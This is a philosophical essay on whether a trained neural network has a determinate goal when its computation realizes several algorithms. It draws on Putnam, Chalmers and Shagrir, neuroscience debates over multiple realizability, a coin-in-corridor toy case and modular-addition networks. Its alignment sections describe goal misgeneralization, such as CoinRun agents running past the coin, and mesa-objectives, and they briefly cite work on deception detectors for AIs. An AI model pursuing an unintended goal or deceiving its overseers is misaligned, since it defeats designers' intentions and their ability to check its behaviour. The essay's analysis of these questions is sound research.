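# Does a trained model have a determinate goal if its computation realizes many algorithms?

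## The question and the argument behind it

A neural network is a program that nobody writes line by line. Engineers choose a task, a way to score performance, and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights little by little until the network scores well. The network often works without anyone knowing how, so people predict what it will do next by attributing goals to it. They say that the chess program wants checkmate, the chatbot wants to please its user, or the robot has learned to want the wrong thing.

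This language has spread as AI systems have begun to work as agents that browse, write code and carry out long projects on their own. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine, a mathematician, accepts that calculators and compilers have no goals, but he thinks the question of whether agents have them deserves a proper answer. That would require definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a system has either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, uses "want" in a less demanding, "purely behaviorist sense", meaning that the agent behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about some state of affairs, and that the word helps to predict what it will do next.

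Philosophers of computation have argued for decades that one physical system can run several computations at the same time, and since 2025 experiments have found this in small trained networks. If a network runs several algorithms with different goals, there may be no fact about which goal is the network's. People who talk about what a network wants usually assume that it has a single goal, which an observer can get right or wrong. If there is no such fact, a dispute over what the network "really" wants has no right answer.

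### Four levels of description

Assessing that suggestion requires distinguishing four kinds of description. The lowest level describes physical states, which are voltages on a chip or, at the level of detail researchers usually use, the numbers that pass between the network's units as it processes an input. The input-output function pairs each input with an output and leaves out everything between them. An algorithm specifies the intermediate steps and variables. A goal is the outcome toward which the steps, or the behaviour, tend.

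Philosophers more often count three levels. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, describe them as a physical level, a functional level of abstract structure, and a semantic level that concerns what the system's states are about. For goals, the functional level must be split into the input-output function and the algorithm that computes it, because many algorithms can compute the same function. A system's algorithm is therefore always at least as indeterminate as its function, as Papayannopoulos and colleagues note.

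Implementation, or realization, is the relation between a network and an algorithm it runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it in terms of cause and effect. Their definition uses a mapping, a rule that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects, under that mapping, as making the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. Their running example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two verdicts. To show that a network implements it, a researcher looks for a pattern of activity that corresponds to the verdict on the first pair, sets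 the pattern to the opposite verdict, and checks that the final answer flips. The definition does not specify which mappings are admissible, and which algorithms a network counts as implementing depends heavily on that choice.

Multiple realizability means that many different systems can have the same function, algorithm or mental state. For example, a mouse and a computer program can both search for cheese. Multiple computation is the converse, where one system, over one stretch of time, satisfies the conditions for running several different algorithms. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, give the example of a logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for "true", and OR if low voltage does. On their view, there may be no fact of the matter as to which function it computes.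 Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, warn against confusing multiple computation with multiple realizability, or with the harmless case in which different parts of a brain run different computations.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come closest in print to denying that a network has a determinate goal. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Part of their case is multiple realizability. Different systems may seek cheese through quite different internal processes, so a detector that works on one may fail on another. That makes a goal hard to find, but it doesn't show that any particular system lacks one. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a single system may contain several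 algorithms for seeking cheese. This is more relevant to whether the system's goal is determinate, but those algorithms all seek cheese, and the goal is indeterminate only if the algorithms seek different things.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A trained network satisfies the conditions for implementing several different algorithms.
2. Some of these algorithms contain different goals, or one contains a goal and another contains none.
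3. Nothing further about the network, its history or its surroundings selects one of them as the algorithm that fixes its goal.
4. So there is no fact about which goal the network has.

An earlier version of this argument concerned human minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed that a mental state is a state of a computation the brain carries out. He turned against the idea in 1988, in a passage that Hemmo and Shenker quote, because the trouble with physical systems is "that they have too many" functional organizations. If each computation that a brain implements comes with its own mind, one brain has many minds. Hemmo and Shenker sort the replies into two groups. Some philosophers define computation more narrowly to exclude most of the rival computations, which amounts to rejecting step 1. Others accept the rivals but look for something that makes one of them special, which amounts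 to rejecting step 3.

Both experiment and theory support Step 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several algorithms that passed the standard causal tests on one small network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof that, under some mild conditions and with no limit on the mappings, a network implements every algorithm for the task it solves. The proof covers only algorithms that share the network's input-output behaviour, so it does not justify ascribing an algorithm that would have produced different outputs.

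Step 2 gets less discussion than it should. Plenty of algorithms differ without differing in their goals, such as two ways of calculating the same distance. The step also takes for granted that a network has its goal by way of an algorithm. Somebody who uses "want" in the behaviourist sense can refuse this. On that usage, algorithms that always behave alike have the same goal whatever their inner steps, so a plurality of such algorithms leaves the goal where it was. (The behaviour may still fit more than one goal, but that is a separate difficulty and does not come from counting algorithms.)

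The argument depends mostly on step 3, which claims that nothing selects one of the many algorithms. A defender must rule out every candidate: an algorithm's simplicity, the course of training, the network's pattern of errors, and its success or failure on unfamiliar inputs.

### A corridor with a coin

A toy case lets us check these steps by hand. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent stands in one cell and a coin lies in another. The input is the pair of positions, which always differ, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible inputs. The output is a command, "left" or "right". During training the coin always lies in cell 5, so only four inputs occur, with the agent in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4.

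We can compare three programs. Program A calculates how far from the coin each of the two moves would leave the agent, and outputs the move with the smaller distance. Program B outputs "right" whatever the input, so in cell 5 the agent bumps into the wall. Program C is a table with 20 entries, one for each input, each copied from A's output for that input.

| Inputs | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
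| Coin in cell 5 (training) | 4 | right | right | right |
| Coin to the agent's right, but not in cell 5 | 6 | right | right | right |
| Coin to the agent's left | 10 | left | right | left |

All three programs perform perfectly in training. A and B give different outputs on the ten inputs where the coin is to the left, while A and C give the same output on every input.

Two algorithms are *training-equivalent* if they behave the same on the training inputs but differ on some other input, as A and B do. They are *fully equivalent* if they behave the same on every possible input, as A and C do. The terms also apply to goals. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are training-equivalent because they call for the same moves in training but different moves elsewhere. "Reach the coin in as few steps as possible" and "get closer to the coin at every step" are fully equivalent because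 they call for the same move on all 20 inputs.

Training fixes four of the 20 outputs and leaves 16 free, so 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, different input-output functions have a perfect training record and are therefore training-equivalent. Most of them are so irregular that no one would describe them as having a goal.

The corridor is a simplified version of the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

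### What alignment researchers mean by a goal

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, a policy is the rule that gives a system's action for each situation. In the corridor, A and C have the same policy and B has a different one. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step. Engineers use one in training, such as 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. An observer can also posit one afterwards to explain what the system does.

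Some researchers locate the goal inside the model. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count a system as an optimizer if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. When a trained model is an optimizer, the objective it uses in its search is its *mesa-objective*. *Inner alignment* is the match between this objective and the one the model was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and the two goals lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

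By this definition, program A is a very small optimizer with the coin as its objective. Program C has exactly the same policy as A but contains no search, so it has no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues accept the general point that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically implements, not on its input-output behaviour. Claims about mesa-objectives are therefore open to the argument from many algorithms. If a network implements both A and C, the definition seems to imply both that the network has a mesa-objective and that it has none.

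*Goal misgeneralization* means that a model stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended. A network with B's policy is a simple example, since it goes to the right-hand end while the coin is behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by behaviour. The definition requires only that the model's behaviour be consistent with the unintended goal. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and the model need not represent any of them internally. So B can misgeneralize its goal without having a mesa-objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to training in which situations that distinguish "go to the corner" from "go to the cheese" are rare, so that a policy with the wrong goal loses hardly any reward.

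### No fact, or not enough evidence

Step 4 claims that the goal is indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes one hypothesis about it true and its rivals false. Underdetermination is weaker. It means that the available evidence does not settle which hypothesis is true, though there may be a fact that does. A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, takes the contrast from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that rival theories in natural science are merely underdetermined, while rival accounts of what a language's words refer to are indeterminate. Moore adds that the missing fact is one that would settle the choice between the accounts. Somebody who thinks a network's goal is indeterminate can therefore agree that much about the network is settled, including every move it will make, and deny only that any of this favours one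 description of the goal over another.

Both conditions can appear in the same discussion. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls the attribution of goals and beliefs to language models "very underdetermined", because observers have to guess at both together, whereas they can usually take an animal's hunger or fear for granted. Better evidence could help with this problem. The paper also suggests that some questions about exactly which proposition a person believes have no deeper answer, so no evidence could settle them.

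When two hypotheses about a brain both fit the data, one can always hope that a finer measurement will decide between them. There is less reason for that hope with neural networks because, as Geiger and colleagues observe, researchers can record and alter any part of a network, limited only by computing power. If two hypotheses about a network's goal both fit the results of all such tests, it would be hard to say what further fact could decide between them.

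Vagueness is a separate issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of obesity: in a borderline case, we come to suspect that the problem is the concept, not our tests. "Goal" is surely vague in this way, and people will disagree about whether a thermostat has one. But a term can be indeterminate without being vague. Brian Weatherson's *Vagueness as Indeterminacy* gives the example of "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it, which was indeterminate between two definite quantities. A model's goal could likewise be indeterminate between "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", which are both definite.

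Indeterminacy also differs from having several goals at once. A delivery robot may aim both to arrive on time and to save its battery, and a complete account of it lists both. This possibility leaves a gap in the argument. If implementing an algorithm with a goal is enough for having that goal, steps 1 and 2 imply that the network has many goals, which is odd but still a matter of fact. The conflict over A and C would also disappear, because a network that implements A would have A's objective whether or not it implements C. To reach step 4, the argument has to assume that at most one of the implemented algorithms can determine the network's goal. People who speak of "the" goal of a model assume this but seldom defend it.

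The argument's force differs between the two kinds of equivalence. If a network has been trained only on the four inputs, we cannot tell from its training record whether it will follow the coin or keep to the right. But when the agent is in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1, A and B give different commands, and the network outputs one or the other. So no network can match both A and B on all 20 inputs, and if implementation has to hold for all of them, step 1 is false of this pair. Not knowing which policy the network has learned is underdetermination, and a test with the coin on the left can reduce it.

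No placement of the coin can distinguish A from C. Any difference between them lies inside the network, and if liberal mappings let one network implement both, the threat of indeterminacy is real. However, they are equivalent only in a corridor of five cells. If a sixth cell is added, program A still works, but the table has no entry for the new positions. Geiger and colleagues argue that people who explain a system almost always also want to know how it would respond to unfamiliar inputs and further learning. The number of fully equivalent pairs of algorithms therefore depends on which inputs one counts as possible, and nobody has specified these for a language model.

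## Multiple realizability and its critics in neuroscience

Many different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and philosophers were debating what follows from this long before anyone counted the algorithms in a neural network. The debate began with an attack on the identity theory, the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, argued that the theory implied a single physical-chemical state shared by mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrial life when they are in pain, and impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. Because the theory covers every mental state, one counterexample would refute it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that researchers could find one, such as hunger with different physical correlates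 in a mammal and an octopus. He admitted that the two might have evolved the same physical correlates, since they evolved nearly identical eye structures from different kinds of cells. But he rejected saving the theory by defining "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state.

Putnam proposed functional states in place of brain states. He defined them using a machine table, which lists the probability of each next state and each output, given the current internal state and sensory inputs. On his account, a creature is in pain when its state has the right place in such a table, whatever the creature is made of. His evidence was that people first recognize hunger or thirst by behaviour. Similar behaviour is some reason to expect a similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry. He added that a creature capable of pain must have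 something like a "preference function", on which pain ranks low.

Putnam also remarked that one system can realize many such automata at once. This did not trouble him in 1967, but he later used it to argue against his own theory. His definition requires only that a creature have at least one description of the right kind, and it assumes that all such descriptions agree about when the creature is in pain. If two qualifying descriptions had different preference functions, the definition would not determine which preferences were the creature's own.

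Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science above physics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is a generalization about monetary exchanges. These can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques, so a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives that appears in no law of physics. Fodor expected the same to be true of psychology and neurology, because a nervous system may well achieve one psychological end by many neurological means. He accepted that each individual exchange or thought is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism, but denied that events of one psychological kind must also belong to one physical kind.

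Later writers applied the argument to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan's suggestion that a mental state might have many possible neural bases even in one person at one moment. Like earlier versions, this one concerns many bases for one state.

### Brain maps and the choice of grain

Neuroscientists seldom work as if Putnam were right. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, point out that neuroscientists rarely study "brain states" but instead study activity in brain areas, whose borders they draw partly by psychological function and partly by comparing species. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map, still a common reference, divides the human cortex into 47 areas. Brodmann studied 55 species in 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers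 distinguished 32 visual processing areas in the macaque monkey and expected the organization to carry over to humans. Brain imaging depends on similar assumptions. Researchers average scans over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale argue that no pattern would remain unless the brains had a great deal in common.

They argue that multiple realizability had looked so obvious because philosophers used a coarse grain for minds and a fine grain for brains. If an octopus and a human share hunger just because both seek food, their brains may also match by an equally loose standard. If every difference between their brains counts, then it should also count that they seek different foods, in different ways and under different conditions, so their hunger differs too. When the grain is the same for both, mental and neural kinds again correspond one to one. The journal version, *Multiple realizability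 revisited* (1999), also blames people for asking whether two states are the same without saying what they are classifying them for.

This is convincing about hunger but less clear as a general rule, because there is no common scale for comparing how coarse "seeks food" and "has a six-layered cortex" are. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, notes that both multiple realization and the identity theory become trivial if anyone may pair any level of function with any level of structure. She prefers to start from the functions and structures that neuroscientists use, and she finds evidence there for Putnam's view. Price and Friston studied people with brain damage who could still do tasks such as naming pictures at normal levels. The damage was in areas that are active when healthy people do these tasks, and the patients' scans showed activity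 in entirely distinct areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in healthy people was necessary for the tasks. Healthy people also differ in such scans, and researchers usually treat the differences as noise. The averaging that impressed Bechtel and Mundale may therefore hide some of the variation in dispute.

Biologists use the term degeneracy when structurally different elements perform the same function, and Figdor treats multiple realization in the brain as a special case of it. She also denies that comparisons between species assume that their brain areas are the same. Evolutionary theory gives researchers a reason to look for corresponding areas, but each correspondence is a hypothesis, and closer study may turn up differences. For Figdor, whether an example counts as multiple realization depends on how finely functions are classified. People can read a word through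 its meaning or through the sounds its letters stand for. If psychologists classify these routes as two functions, reading is no longer an example of one function with two bases.

### Corkscrews, eyes and neurons

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro made the worry about classification more precise with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal does not make them different realizations. If two devices do differ in the properties that remove the cork, Shapiro argues that they belong to different kinds, because few laws will cover both except "numbingly dull" ones, such as that every mousetrap can catch mice. On his argument, neither case involves a single scientifically useful kind with several realizations.

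Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro compares properties of the same object, whereas scientific explanations usually show how the properties of parts produce those of a whole. On that view, two corkscrews can be equally rigid because of quite different arrangements of atoms, so rigidity has two realizations after all. Ken Aizawa adds cases of compensation, in which several properties jointly produce a result and a change in one cancels a change in another. For example, a tall narrow tank can hold exactly as much as a short wide one. The tanks' dimensions determine their volume, so the difference between them is relevant, even though the volumes are identical. Aizawa's reply is stronger because it needs no special theory of parts and wholes.

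Shapiro and Thomas Polger later replaced the dilemma with a test. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they require that two systems perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and that the differences contribute to the sameness of function. Identical behaviour is not enough, because different psychological functions can produce it. Camera eyes and compound eyes pass the test. Ferrets whose visual input was redirected to the auditory cortex fail it when compared with normal ferrets, because they are worse at visual discrimination.

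A further condition excludes variation that only corresponds to individual differences in the function. Aizawa and Gillett had offered the light-sensitive pigments of the human eye, which vary between people with normal colour vision, as an example of multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro reply that this variation comes with small differences in the colour vision itself. Aizawa and Gillett deny that scientists always split a category when they find several mechanisms under it, and say that scientists sometimes keep it. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that Polger and Shapiro's test is so strict that it would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which an organism maintains a function while its parts change.

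Rosa Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that whether a function is multiply realizable depends on how strictly it is specified. A familiar thought experiment replaces neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Cao counts a neuron's changes to its own state among its outputs, since they alter how it will respond later. Neurons also do much more than fire. ATP, for instance, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. A replacement would have to reproduce all such effects at the right speed, which few materials could do. Her argument concerns the whole range of a brain's functions, however. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about the multiple realizability of very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there. Walking to a coin in a five-cell corridor is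 surely such a capacity.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Researchers can describe both the function and the mechanism of one lobster neural circuit in numbers. The circuit, part of a small cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely the circuit's properties must be set for the rhythm to appear. They modelled it as a pacemaker and two follower neurons, connected by seven inhibitory synapses. The pacemaker and one follower came in five versions each, and the other follower in six. Four synapses could take five strengths, from zero to strong enough to override the receiving cell, and the other three could take six. The researchers simulated all 5<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> = 20,250,000 combinations.

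About 20 per cent of them, 4,047,375 circuits, produced bursts in the right order. To set a stricter standard, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including its period and the length of each burst. They kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2 per cent of all the circuits tested. All 150 combinations of model neurons occurred among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. The seventh, from one follower to the other, exceeded 3 nanosiemens, a low value, in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

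Nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed, so the result doesn't show that any mechanism will do. The successful ones look like examples of Aizawa's compensation, since success depends on the balance among properties rather than the value of each. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports similar variety in a different model. Among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

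Simulations can show that a circuit could produce the rhythm, but not that animals use it. Nowotny and Rabinovich's *Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether databases of models are adequate for deciding how animals build their circuits. Measurements give some support to the idea that different circuits can produce the same rhythm. Marder's *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (2018) reports that many of the important parameters vary two- to sixfold in real crustaceans. Crabs maintain the rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity, but extreme changes make it break down and reveal differences between animals. Circuits that match under ordinary conditions are therefore not fully equivalent, much as the 20-entry table matches the distance-calculating program only until someone adds a sixth cell.

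Bechtel and Mundale's objection still applies. In every one of these circuits, a pacemaker inhibits two followers, which fire as they recover. Described that way, the circuits are one realization with adjustable settings, but they count as hundreds of thousands if each set of synapse strengths is a separate realization.

### The clock and the pizza

The same disagreement arises over trained networks, even though researchers can inspect every number in them. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) distinguishes two algorithms that small networks use for it. Both begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. A "clock" network multiplies the coordinates of the points in a way that adds their angles. A "pizza" network averages the points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at half the sum of the angles or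 directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the right answer either way. For 9 and 5, at 270 and 150 degrees, the average is at 210 degrees. Doubling that gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is two o'clock.

The difference shows in how strongly each network favours its answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza network's score for a candidate answer *c* to *a* + *b* as

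|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *k* sets how fast the numbers wind around the circle. The clock network's score lacks the factor that contains *a* − *b*. On a 12-hour clock with one turn of the circle, 7 + 7, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all make 2. The clock formula gives that answer a score of 1 every time, while the pizza formula gives 1, 0.5 and 0. In the last case the points are opposite and their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. Real networks use a handful of values of *k*, and points that are opposite for one value need not be opposite for another.

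McCracken and colleagues then argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that clock and pizza networks carry out one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For instance, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. In the networks, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the clusters together single one out. In a pizza network for arithmetic modulo 59, for example, the neurons of one cluster respond to numbers about four apart. After the researchers remapped the inputs, the pizza neurons looked identical to the simpler neurons their account describes.

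These findings are compatible because the networks share a strategy and differ in how they carry out one step of it. Which description is better depends on what it is used for. The shared strategy is enough to explain why a network has several clusters, but predicting which sums will get a weak score requires knowing whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The two kinds of network compute the same function only if the function's output is taken to be the winning answer rather than the full set of scores.

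### How finely to describe a goal

Whether two models have the same goal also depends on the grain of description. Suppose agents in the corridor can also stay put. One agent always walks to the coin. Another walks to it only when it is at most two cells away, and otherwise stays put. Both seek the coin, if seeking it means sometimes moving toward it and never away. On a finer description, the first will walk any distance for a coin and the second will walk at most two cells. An even finer description could cover what each agent would do with two coins, or with a coin stuck to the floor. A claim that two models have the same goal is incomplete unless it specifies how much of this behavior has to match. The more that has to match, the fewer models will share the goal.

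For a single agent, however, describing its goal at a finer or coarser grain does not create a rival goal. The agent that stays put when the coin is far away seeks the coin and, more specifically, seeks only nearby coins. Both descriptions are true, just as a scarlet coat is also red. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" do conflict, and an argument for indeterminacy must rest on goals that conflict in this way.

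Some brain structures have several functions. Figdor reports that Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, also appears to help process grammar and musical structure and perceive rhythmic motion. But such an area can do different jobs in different networks, and the surrounding activity can determine which job it is doing. Multiple computation offers no equally obvious way to choose between the candidates.

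Putnam's thesis supports Rajcic and Søgaard's warning about goal detectors, but it cannot by itself show that any one model's goal is indeterminate. Saying that two systems realize the same goal by different means assumes that each system has that goal. An argument for indeterminacy would have to show that one system fits several competing goals.

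## One physical system, many computations

Putnam's charge that physical systems have too many functional organizations rests on an argument in the appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If the proof is sound, a rock runs every such machine, including any that would be enough for a mind or a goal.

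### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof step by step. The example uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, producing the sequence ABABABA. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it slightly. He divides the period into seven one-minute intervals. The physical states that the rock passes through in each interval form a group, and none of the seven groups overlap. If the odd-numbered groups count as A and the even-numbered groups as B, the rock's history matches the automaton's.

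The same method works for any automaton without inputs or outputs. Hemmo and Shenker show how little the physics constrains the result. If we label eight successive states of a system alternately 1 and 0, it computes 10101010, but if we label the first four 1 and the last four 0, the same process computes 11110000. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computational descriptions are relative to an observer.

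Putnam admitted that his proof does not extend directly to systems with inputs and outputs, such as neural networks, because a rock cannot take in the right inputs or give the right outputs. He claimed instead that any system with the right inputs and outputs realizes every automaton that shares them. Chalmers illustrates this with two automata. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. On Putnam's claim, any system that runs the first also runs the second. A system's inner computation would then add nothing to a description of its behaviour, and any agent that always walks to the coin in the five-cell corridor would be running both the distance-calculating program A and the lookup table C.

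### Chalmers's reply

Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. Chalmers argues that implementation also requires that if the system were in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it would move to a state that maps to B. The rock fails this test because slightly different surroundings at 12:03 could have pushed it into a state outside the mapping. It also fails because most automata have states that don't come up in a particular run, and Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to these. The rock therefore matches a *trace*, the record of one run, and not the automaton.

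Chalmers then shows that these requirements are easier to meet than they seem. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. With the dial at 1, successive clock states stand for the run that took place. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that starts from one of the unused states. Further settings are used in the same way until every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart. All the required conditionals then hold, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers attributes this result to the automata, which can only follow fixed sequences of states.

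Adding inputs lets the sequences branch, but a similar mapping still works. If a system also records every input it receives, its physical state is different after every possible series of inputs, and we can map each one to whatever state the automaton should be in. The machine that always outputs zero, with a dial and a recorder attached, therefore also implements the prime-testing machine. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive" and takes it as a sign that an automaton whose states have no parts is the wrong model of a mind.

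His replacement is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states are lists of components. Each component changes by its own rule, which may depend on the other components. To implement such an automaton, a system needs a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must interact correctly for every combination of their values. The recorder trick now requires every region to record the whole previous state. With three components, the system triples in size at each step and reaches about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size after 100 steps.

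This restores the difference between A and C. On Chalmers's account, a network implements A only if it has a separate part for each of the two distances that A compares, and altering one part alone changes the command as A predicts. A stored table of 20 answers has no such parts.

Chalmers lists two remaining problems. First, impossibly large systems would still count as implementing computations that they do not seem to run, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude them. Second, the demand for separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move variables around in memory. Yet if any pattern across the whole system may count as a component, the new requirement is no stricter than the old one. This problem matters for neural networks because one variable may be spread over many units, and because the triviality proof that Geiger and colleagues discuss depends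 on unrestricted mappings.

Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This has some force against computational theories of experience, since it is hard to see how connections a brain isn't using at a given moment could affect what it feels then. It has much less force when applied to goals, because saying that an agent seeks the coin is partly a claim about where it would go if the coin were somewhere else, and a trace contains no information about that.

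### A gate with three levels

Chalmers's account allows a system to implement more than one automaton. A system that implements a complex automaton usually implements simpler ones too, and a computer can run two programs at once. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* constructs a more troublesome case, in which the same parts run two equally complex computations at the same time.

His example is a gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (under 2.5 volts), medium (2.5 to 5) or high (5 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe the gate in terms of 0 and 1, one must decide whether medium counts as 0 or 1. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case.

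| Inputs | Output | Medium grouped with low | Medium grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both use the same voltages in the same wires and hold for every possible input, without depending on a Putnam-style list of unrelated states, so the gate satisfies Chalmers's conditions for both functions.

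A row of four such gates computes either four ANDs or four ORs. Making a circuit larger doesn't necessarily settle which computation it performs, even though the line between 0 and 1 must be drawn at the same voltage for every gate, either 5 volts or 2.5. Shagrir illustrates this with a second gate, whose output is always at the level of its lower input, so it computes AND on both groupings. If the two kinds of gate alternate, starting with the second, the circuit computes AND-AND-AND-AND when medium counts as 0, and AND-OR-AND-OR when it counts as 1. Shagrir thinks engineers could build very large circuits this way, although he has no proof that the method extends to whatever computation a mind requires.

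If one physical system can implement several computations, and running the right computation is enough for having a mind, then one machine could have two minds, or even two copies of the same mind in different states, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one. Chalmers is willing to accept this. He suggests ascribing a mind to a system paired with one of the automata it implements, not to the system alone. Goals could be ascribed to such pairs too, but then it makes no sense to ask for *the* goal of a network.

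### Regrouping and relabelling

Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish Shagrir's gate from a similar case, the ordinary two-level gate, which computes AND or OR depending on which voltage stands for "true". They call Shagrir's case functional indeterminacy because the two descriptions of the gate group its physical states differently. The first groups medium voltages with low ones, and the second groups them with high ones. They call the two-level case interpretative indeterminacy because the groups stay the same and only their meanings change.

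Regrouping physical states can change which function a gate computes in ways that relabelling cannot. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout turns AND into OR, but no such swap converts between ordinary OR and exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Regrouping does convert between them in another of their gates, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. This gate computes exclusive OR when medium counts as low, and ordinary OR when medium counts as high. Putnam's rock is the extreme case of regrouping, with no limit on which physical states may count as the same state.

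Relabelling also affects arithmetic. A slide rule physically adds two lengths, but people use it to multiply because its scales are logarithmic. Fresco and colleagues put both kinds of case under one definition. They call a system multiply specifiable if someone can apply the same labels to its physical inputs and outputs in two ways that yield different functions. They hold that what any multiply specifiable system computes is indeterminate, but leave open whether regrouping is a separate kind of indeterminacy.

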